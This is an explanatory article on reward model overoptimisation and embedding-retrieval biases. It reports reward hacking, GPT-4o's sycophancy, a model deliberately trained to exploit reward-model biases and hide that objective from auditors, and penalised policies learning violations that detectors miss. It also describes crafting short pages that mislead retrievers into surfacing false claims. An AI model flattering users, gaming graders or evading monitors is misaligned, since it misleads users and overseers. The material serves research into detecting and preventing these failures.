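| 0.5 | 1.6% | 85.5% | 12.9% | 2.10 | 1.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 47.3% | 52.7% | 2.53 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

At first the policy mostly replaces lazy answers with honest ones, and the true reward rises along with the proxy. Once the lazy answers are gone, the policy can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing honest answers with flattering ones. The proxy reward then rises while the true reward does not, which is called reward hacking. Someone who watched only the proxy column would see steady improvement throughout.

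### When more training makes the answers worse

Finding where the true reward peaks in a real system requires measuring it, and having people judge thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimised the policy's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

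They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but it still changes which answers come out, with a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

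best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves start at zero, rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score there is 1.25, in units of its standard deviation. Picking the best of 60,000 answers instead raises the divergence to about 10 and lowers the gold score to 1.16, even though the proxy score increases. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

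Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the result well.

The fall in the gold score shows that independent, bell-shaped noise in the proxy reward can't be the whole explanation. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus such noise, optimising it would waste some effort on the noise but would never make the answers worse. With equal variance in the noise and the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of true reward. Another likely cause is that the proxies learned from answers the original policy wrote. An optimised policy writes different answers (the policy-induced distribution), and the further these are from the training data, the less reason there is to trust the proxy's scores.

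Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but didn't overoptimise more. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

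Their experiment used GPT-3 models, and it left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an answer to that question. They prove that, in a simplified model, no policy can gain more true reward than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data term arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those. The best of m random draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with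 m.

Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.001 and M = 300,000. The ceiling is then 3.58, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it to only 3.77. The ceiling stops rising once K passes 6.4, so further divergence risks overoptimisation with no possible benefit. Developers have usually had to find a safe amount of divergence by trial and error. Aouad and colleagues argue that the safe amount should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

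A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between the √(log M) and log M formulas was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. The evidence that more data brings sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

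The experiment has two important gaps. A model again replaced human labellers, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Instead, they sampled 8,192 answers per question from a fixed model and either picked the one with the highest proxy score or reweighted them all with the formula for π*. In real training, the policy changes step by step, and each step affects which answers the reward model scores next.

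### Flattery in GPT-4o

Commercial training has no gold model to show where the peak was. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early usage for the next two days and responded late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

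OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update combined changes to do with user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger.

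A useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The thumbs signal may be right about most other answers, but the combined reward now favours flattery here, and the policy will exaggerate that small lead as it did with the business plan.

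OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't required to check for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

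Another weakness of the user trial was that OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which had also supplied the new reward signal. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers' judgement didn't depend on this feedback, and only they found any sign of the problem.

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider an optional early testing phase for users, and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. The explanation doesn't include results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the problem.

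### Goblins

A second case has better evidence and a much less harmful result. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After complaints in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, the company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1 and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

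Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

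The prompt explained part of this, but the investigators suspected that training was adding to it. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The signal was supposed to measure playfulness, and creature metaphors were a spurious feature that often accompanied playfulness.

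Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. The formula for π* treats every question separately, so under it a reward that applies only to Nerdy conversations should leave all others unchanged. But a real policy uses the same weights for every conversation, so training on some can change its behavior in others. Developers therefore can't assume that a flawed reward will affect behavior only under the conditions where it applies.

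OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Answers that a policy writes during reinforcement learning can become examples for later training, in which a model learns to imitate them. If many of them contain goblins, the next model starts out with a higher probability of writing "goblin", even if the original reward has gone. The company found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

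OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to its prompt in Codex.

Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, and employees found them funny enough to report. A slight bias in how a model describes political parties or medical risks would be harder to spot. Reward models can also inherit such biases from their backbones, like the preferences for "love" and "freedom", even when no developer designed a signal to encourage them.

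### A model taught about reward-model biases

In both incidents, the models repeated behavior that the reward had reinforced. A policy might instead learn a general rule, such as "do whatever reward models like". It would then exploit any flaw it knew about, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model at Anthropic to do this.

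The researchers began by inventing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, Python code scores higher if its variable names follow an unidiomatic style, and advice to see a doctor lowers the score. A language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos and blog posts that presented these biases as fact, and the researchers continued pretraining the model under study on these documents. At this stage, the model exploited the biases no more than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

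The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, first by having it imitate examples and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that actually had those 47. They removed any example in which one of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized those five.

The model also exploited the remaining five biases substantially more as training went on. Marks and colleagues measured this by giving it ordinary chat questions and having another model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, judge whether each bias applied and whether the answer showed it. The rewards had not favoured these five biases, so the model must have drawn on the documents it was trained on earlier.

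In a second test, the model received several news articles and a question about one of them. Another article reported a newly discovered bias in reward models that hadn't appeared anywhere in training, such as a preference for code blocks. In that case, the model put part of its answer to a question about solar panels in a code block. To check whether the model was just imitating whatever the articles mentioned, the researchers also tested articles that attributed the same sort of preference to someone else. The model followed the preferences more often when the articles attributed them to reward models.

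By default, the model sometimes revealed what it was doing when asked, so the researchers trained it not to, to make it harder to audit. They then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training. The three teams with access to its weights and training data worked out what it had learned, but the fourth, which could only chat with it, did not. Later work has looked for faster methods. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-word predictions of fine-tuned models with those of the models they started from. For models with injected biases, the words that had become more likely pointed to about a third of the biases.

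The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation is possible, but under unusually favourable conditions. The documents stated the biases outright, and the training rewarded 47 of them. A real policy would have to learn about reward models from scattered text, though researchers now publish lists of what reward models overvalue. Whether ordinary training has the same effect is an open question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a test for it. The test uses invented documents to teach a model that its grader favours one thing while another authority, such as its users or the law, favours something else. Repeating this with copies saved at different points in reinforcement learning shows whether the model's choices increasingly follow the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward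 seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

### Detectors used as penalties

If developers respond to reward hacking by building a classifier to detect it and subtracting points whenever it flags an output, the classifier becomes part of the reward. Training then rewards the policy for exploiting the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

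Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, sets out when this goes wrong. Training can favour breaking a rule whenever doing so brings more expected reward, after penalties, than keeping it. In symbols, the condition is

v · R − d · P > c · R

A model might get a reward of 1 for completing a task and a penalty of 1 if a detector notices that it broke a rule. If its chance of earning the reward is 90% when it breaks the rule and 50% when it doesn't, breaking the rule gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 40%. A detector with 90% recall can still miss almost every violation of a particular type, because recall is an average over all the violations in a test set. Baum and Hochberg (2026) conclude in *Fixed or just hidden?* that training against an imperfect detector can favour violations that the detector misses.

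Some training algorithms largely cancel out an increase in the penalty. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's score is rescaled by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If seven answers earn 1 and an eighth breaks a rule and earns −P, the eighth answer's rescaled score is −2.65 whether P is 1 or 100. *TAP* (2026) makes the same point about agents that carry out tasks, and adds that the penalty has no effect on groups in which no violation occurs. Where the algorithm does respond to the penalty's size, the penalty can be too small or too large. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), weak or infrequent penalties fail to stop reward hacking, while a penalty that dominates the reward risks teaching the policy mainly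 to evade it.

In Hochberg's mathematical model, penalties restore honest effort on tasks that the policy is confident it can solve, but problems arise on other tasks. He finds two measures that need not favour concealment: repairing the flaw so that cheating brings no reward, whether or not anyone detects it, and rewarding the policy for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved. Some researchers still hope to train models directly against detectors that read the models' internal state. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) investigate when such training produces honesty and when it produces better-hidden deception.

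*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use a detector without putting it into the reward. The method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons, "retain" and "forget", to every layer of the policy and freezes the original weights. When the detector flags an answer, the answer keeps its full reward, but the resulting update changes only the forget neurons. Unflagged answers update both sets. After training, the developer deletes the forget neurons, which also removes the unwanted behaviour if the method has worked. Since a flag never lowers the policy's reward, nothing in training favours avoiding the detector.

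They tested this on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles that the model could solve honestly or cheat on in three ways, only one of which the detector recognised. After training with a penalty, the model cheated undetected on about 26% of puzzles, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, removing the forget neurons reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

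It is less clear why deleting neurons trained on detected cheating should also remove undetected cheating. One reason, specific to reinforcement learning, is that a policy already earning full reward by cheating in one way has little to gain from discovering another. This fits the puzzle experiment, where the other two kinds of cheating never became established during training, but not some of the smaller experiments, in which undetected cheating continued throughout training and still disappeared once the neurons were deleted. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget neurons may also absorb most of what the policy learns from undetected cheating, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

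GRAFT often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the neurons that were later deleted. It also relies on some extra training with the forget neurons switched off, ideally on tasks where cheating is impossible, which developers may struggle to find. Without that training, performance fell to near zero in two of six small test environments. The method can also fail outright if what the forget neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds of cheating.

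*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu et al., 2026), a summary of the same work, notes that the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The monitors followed fixed rules with known blind spots, whereas a developer would probably use a language model, whose blind spots are harder to identify. The researchers also chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

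## What do embedding models leave out or distort when they choose what is read?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot looks things up but can use only the documents its search system passes on. A dense retriever usually passes on only the few it ranks highest. If the one document with the right answer ranks 200th, the chatbot answers from worse documents or from what it learned in training, and the answer may read just as well. OpenAI could find its goblins by searching the model's answers, but that kind of search can't reveal a document that the retriever ranked too low.

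Some of these omissions could come from the design, because one list of numbers has to represent everything in a document that anyone might ask about. Others come from what the model learned to treat as relevant during training.

### Three documents on a line

Suppose an embedding were a single number, so that every document and query was a point on a line, and a search returned the two documents nearest to the query. Suppose also that there were three documents, in the order A, B, C. A query to the left of B is nearer to B than to C, and a query to the right of B is nearer to B than to A. B is therefore always one of the two results, so no query can return A and C together.

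With two numbers per embedding, three documents can form a triangle, and any pair can score highest. Adding a fourth document makes some combination impossible again. For example, suppose the four documents are at the corners of a square, with A opposite C and B opposite D, and each document's score is its dot product with the query (the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up). The two diagonals have the same midpoint, so A and C always have the same total score as B and D, and they can't both outscore them. Moving the documents only changes which combination is impossible. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that Radon's theorem guarantees an impossible combination once the number of documents exceeds the number of dimensions plus one.

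Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, state the limit in terms of matrices. Take a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, and write +1 where the document is relevant to the query and −1 where it isn't. The retriever's scores form a second table of the same shape. Each score is the dot product of two lists of d numbers, so the score table has rank d at most, meaning that d rows are enough to build all the others by scaling and adding. The sign rank of the first table is the lowest rank that any table with the same pattern of plus and minus signs can have. Weller and colleagues prove that

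sign rank − 1 ≤ dimensions needed ≤ sign rank

For the three documents and their three pairs, the sign rank is 2, so the embedding needs either 1 or 2 dimensions. The example of the line rules out 1, so it needs 2. Sign rank has no upper limit, so for every embedding size there is some collection of queries that no model of that size can answer correctly, however well its developers train it.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) points out, citing a proof from 1985, that if no query has more than k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve them from a library of any size. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the minimum grows with k and not with the number of documents. Five dimensions could therefore return any pair of documents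 from any library, and current embedding models typically have a thousand or more.

But using only five dimensions would require impractically fine precision. Bangachev and colleagues measure this by the margin, which is how far the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents stay from the threshold between them. For pairs from a library of 50,000 documents, the five-dimensional construction guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, so changing one word in a document could alter the results. Classifiers built on embeddings can fail in a similar way when the embeddings shift. The largest possible margin for pairs is roughly 0.35, and reaching it takes a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. Going from 50,000 documents to 50 million raises that number by only about two-thirds, which helps explain why embeddings of modest size can search enormous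 libraries.

Weller and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic estimate by experiment. They optimized the vectors directly against the correct answers, without using any text, until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. They found the largest number of documents for which this worked at each of several small dimensions, then extrapolated to about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. A real model should do worse, because it has to compute its vectors from text. But these figures depend on the training method as well as the geometry. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, and Bangachev and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss produced working embeddings in far fewer dimensions.

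### Who likes quokkas?

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as quokkas. Exactly two people fit each query. All the right answers come from 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

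The embedding models in the test had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions and included Qwen3 Embedding and Google's Gemini Embedding. They struggled to get 20% of the relevant documents into their top 100 results. In a smaller version of the test with only the 46 relevant people, the best model found fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two results.

BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score. It scores a document by the query's words that appear in it and gives more weight to rare words, so it works like an embedding with one dimension for every word in the language. Its obvious weakness is that it can't match synonyms. Weller and colleagues tested this by replacing the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, so that a query about glasses had to be matched to a document about someone who likes spectacles. BM25's score fell by more than 89%,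 to below those of most embedding models, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%.

Too few dimensions can't be the main reason for these scores, although Weller and colleagues present LIMIT as an illustration of the dimension limit. They fitted the 46-document version into 12 dimensions by direct optimisation. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimensionality alone doesn't explain the failures.

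Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how well retrieval could work with better query vectors. They froze a model's document vectors and used the correct answers to compute the best query vector they could find for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

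This ceiling is generous because, with hundreds of dimensions and only a few relevant documents, some direction will nearly always single those documents out, whether or not it relates to the query's meaning. A model would have to learn to find that direction from the query's words. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, although the same 46 people were the answers to both.

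Wikum and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning can be very hard even when a good solution exists. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small neural network can represent this rule exactly. But because changing one keyword can change the right answer completely, averages over many training examples contain almost no information about the rule, and any method that learns from such averages needs an exponential number of steps. Real searches are unlikely to follow rules this awkward, as the researchers acknowledge.

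### Short, early and literal

LIMIT counts the documents that embedding models miss but doesn't show which kinds they favor. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied this using Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. The researchers turned each fact into a question, such as where someone was educated, and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Each test used 250 pairs, and the main comparison covered six dense retrievers, including the widely used Contriever and Dragon+.

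In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer, so their scores should have been similar. But the retrievers gave higher scores to documents that stated the answer at the beginning, repeated the name in the question, or used the same form of the name as the question, such as "US" instead of "United States". They scored the answering sentence alone above the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. Spurious features like these also mislead classifiers built on image and medical backbones.

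A fifth test compared a document that contained the answer with one that mentioned the same person or thing but didn't answer the question. Most retrievers preferred the document with the answer, but this preference was often weaker statistically than the ones for short, early or literal matches. Contriever without supervised training preferred the document without the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues report these results as t-statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. A high t-statistic shows that a preference is consistent across the pairs, but the preference could still be small.

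The preference for short documents may come partly from how these models build an embedding. Some average the vectors of all the tokens. Suppose a sentence that answers the question has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the query, and the document's nine other sentences are unrelated to the query and to one another. If all ten sentence vectors have the same length, their average has a similarity of only 0.25. A document containing only one vaguely related sentence, with a similarity of 0.3, would rank higher.

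Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the cues in a choice between two documents. One, the foil, repeated the name from the question and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. When the question was who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil said that the game received mixed reviews, and the other document gave the publisher's name between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Choosing at random would pick the document with the answer for about half of the 250 questions, but the six retrievers picked it for between one and six. Two other models, ColBERT v2 and the larger ReasonIR-8B, picked it for 19 and 20.

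The researchers gave GPT-4o each kind of document to measure the effect on a chatbot. It answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the document with the answer. With the foil, it was slightly less accurate than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. A third kind of document added a false answer to the foil. The retrievers ranked it above the correct document every time, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 34% compared with no document.

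Few real documents switch from a Nigerian town to a video game and back, so the failure rates in this test are a poor guide to how often everyday searches fail. Fayyaz and colleagues also chose which document GPT-4o received, whereas a working system usually supplies several, one of which may contain the right answer. The results matter more for deliberate manipulation, because someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim can write a short page that opens with the exact name people will search for.

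### Machine-written text

Earlier studies found that dense retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. If they do, human writing could gradually disappear from what chatbots read. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) noticed that the retrievers in these studies had all received supervised training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages, so they tested when in training the preference appears.

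They used two datasets, SciFact, with 5,183 documents, and NQ320K, with 109,739. Another team had already had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document while keeping its meaning. Xion and Nejdl put both versions into one library and recorded which version of the right document came first. Contriever's results, as percentages of queries, were as follows. (In the remaining cases a wrong document came first.)

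| Contriever's training | SciFact: human first | SciFact: Llama first | NQ320K: human first | NQ320K: Llama first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Then MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Then the same dataset, human version | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| Then the same dataset, Llama version | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Contriever initially preferred human text, but training on MS MARCO reversed that preference. The three other unsupervised models shared no consistent preference before this training. E5, for example, ranked the Llama version first about four times as often as the human one on SciFact but favoured human text on NQ320K. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset favoured Llama's text.

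Contriever gives the best evidence here because the researchers used its published MS MARCO version. They trained the other three models themselves, and those became much worse at the task. One of them ranked a right document first for 46% of SciFact queries before this training and for less than 10% afterwards. The published version of E5, whose supervised training included MS MARCO, supports the finding, since it favoured Llama's text on both datasets.

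Training on text written by a language model also produced a preference for such text in seven of eight cases. This could create a feedback loop as language models write more of the web and more training data. Xion and Nejdl did not test Qwen3 Embedding, which would be an obvious model to check because it was trained first on machine-written pairs.

Xion and Nejdl found evidence against what had been the leading explanation, that retrievers favour machine-written text because it usually has lower perplexity than human text, meaning that a language model can predict its words more easily. They attached a word-prediction head to each retriever's own encoder and measured the perplexity of the human and machine versions of every document. The version with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for the unsupervised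 Contriever on SciFact.

That result counts against the perplexity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the head came from a different training run and its predictions may be unreliable after retrieval training has changed the encoder. Length may also contribute, since Llama's versions were on average 13% shorter in NQ320K and 5% shorter in SciFact, and retrievers favour short documents. But the unsupervised Contriever favoured the longer human versions, so length can't be the whole explanation. Xion and Nejdl do not determine which feature of MS MARCO causes the shift.

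### Looking for the answer it already has

A search for the most popular programming language should find documents that discuss popularity. But the backbone of a modern retriever was trained on a large part of the web and may already associate the question with a particular answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tests whether this makes the retriever favour documents that mention the expected answer.

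The researchers tested eight retrievers on short sentences built from a database of facts. For example, the database lists Mukul Roy as a citizen of India, and the researchers drew Bulgaria as an alternative. They first measured how much more probability the model's word-prediction head gave to "India" than to "Bulgaria" as the next word after "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", or in a blank there. For each retriever, they then sampled 1,000 questions on which the head gave the database's answer the higher probability.

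In the first comparison, one sentence gave Roy's citizenship as Indian and the other as Bulgarian. Both address the question, so a retriever that matched only the person and the topic would pick each equally often. The older retriever DPR ranked the expected answer higher in 62.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6%. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger when the head's preference was stronger, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52.

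The retrievers' choice here is defensible, because the sentence about India is true and most users would want it first. Their choice is harder to defend in the second comparison, which set "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" against "Mukul Roy died in India". The latter contains the expected country but doesn't address the question. DPR preferred this irrelevant sentence in 36.6% of cases, Qwen3-Embedding-4B in 46.1% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 65.0%. These rates varied widely with the type of question. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, they ranged from zero on questions about diplomatic relations to 100% on questions about what kind of thing something is.

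Avigad and colleagues also used real passages and questions with several correct answers. They called an answer known if it was among the model's five most probable predictions, and unknown if it came below twentieth place. Every retriever they evaluated ranked passages supporting known answers higher. All the answers were correct, so accuracy can't explain the difference in ranking. Someone who asks about treatments for a disease might see several passages about the most famous treatment before any that mention a rarer one.

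Avigad and colleagues predict that the same preference could make a retriever return outdated documents after a fact has changed, because its backbone learned the old answer. None of their tests used facts that had changed. They also expect the bias to grow as backbones learn more. The difference between the two Qwen3 models fits that prediction, although they drew a separate sample of questions for each model.

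The preference seems to come from the backbone, like the reward models' preferences for "love" and "freedom". Avigad and colleagues measured the expected answer in the original backbone, before any training for retrieval, and it still predicted the finished retriever's scores for all eight models. The bias is also least useful when search matters most, because a user who wants the standard answer could often have got it from the chatbot without any documents.

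### What the usual remedies can repair

A re-ranker reads each of the retriever's results together with the query, so it doesn't depend on a vector computed before the query was known. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every query correctly. But reading a large collection this way would take far too long, so a re-ranker can only work with what the retriever finds. On the full LIMIT, the best retriever put only about 20% of the relevant documents in its top 100, so even a perfect re-ranker of those results would miss about 80%.

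Re-ranking should work better against the preferences for short documents and early answers, because a document that drops a few places for being long probably stays in the top 100. It may not help with memorised answers, because a re-ranker such as the one Zhang and colleagues released is itself a language model and could favour answers it memorised in training. The three studies of bias focused on retrievers, so they provide little direct evidence about re-rankers.

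Another option is to keep a vector for every token of a document instead of one for the whole. ColBERT and similar multi-vector models compare each token of the query with every token of the document, take the best match and add up the results:

score = Σ (over query tokens) of the highest similarity to any document token

A multi-vector model needs only one good match in a list of likes to find a document for a query about quokkas, and the other items don't weaken that match. In the experiment by Wikum and colleagues, after training on LIMIT queries, a multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

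Theory supports this advantage. According to *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026), earlier work had left open whether a single vector could do nearly as well if it had as many numbers as all the token vectors combined. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) then constructed queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document first, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size suffice. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, further training helped multi-vector models substantially but single-vector models barely.

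Multi-vector models still have the learned preferences, however. Judging by their scoring formula, unrelated sentences shouldn't lower a document's score and repeating a name shouldn't raise it. Yet ColBERT v2, which uses this formula, scored the foil above the document with the answer for 231 of the 250 questions. One possible reason is that each token's vector also depends on the surrounding words, so an answer among unrelated sentences has different vectors from the same answer alone. Storing hundreds of vectors per document also takes a lot of space.

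VentureBeat reported that the LIMIT researchers advised developers to build hybrid systems that combine embeddings with keyword search. This works on LIMIT because BM25, a keyword-search method, works there, and the embeddings can match documents that use a synonym. But keyword search only matches literally, so it would strengthen the preference for exact names. BM25's standard formula also rewards repeated words and penalises long documents, which makes it a poor defence against the foils.

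Keyword search should help more with memorised answers. BM25 counts only words from the query, and neither "India" nor "Bulgaria" appears in the question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, so it would score the two citizenship sentences equally. If the question contains the word "citizenship", BM25 would also tend to rank the sentence about citizenship in Bulgaria above the one about a death in India. These predictions follow from the formula, but Avigad and colleagues did not test them. Developers could also look for blind spots in advance. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that small classifiers can predict where off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular people and things.

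Only the dimension limit is purely a matter of architecture, and current models fail well before they reach it. The poor scores on LIMIT come from both architecture and training. The single-vector models had enough dimensions to represent the right answers, but didn't learn to find them from examples that were enough for a multi-vector model. The preference for short documents may also come from both, since averaging dilutes long texts whatever the training data. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the preference for answers near the start of a document to contrastive training, and found that MS MARCO made it worse. Memorised answers come from the backbone's pretraining, which most retriever developers can't change.

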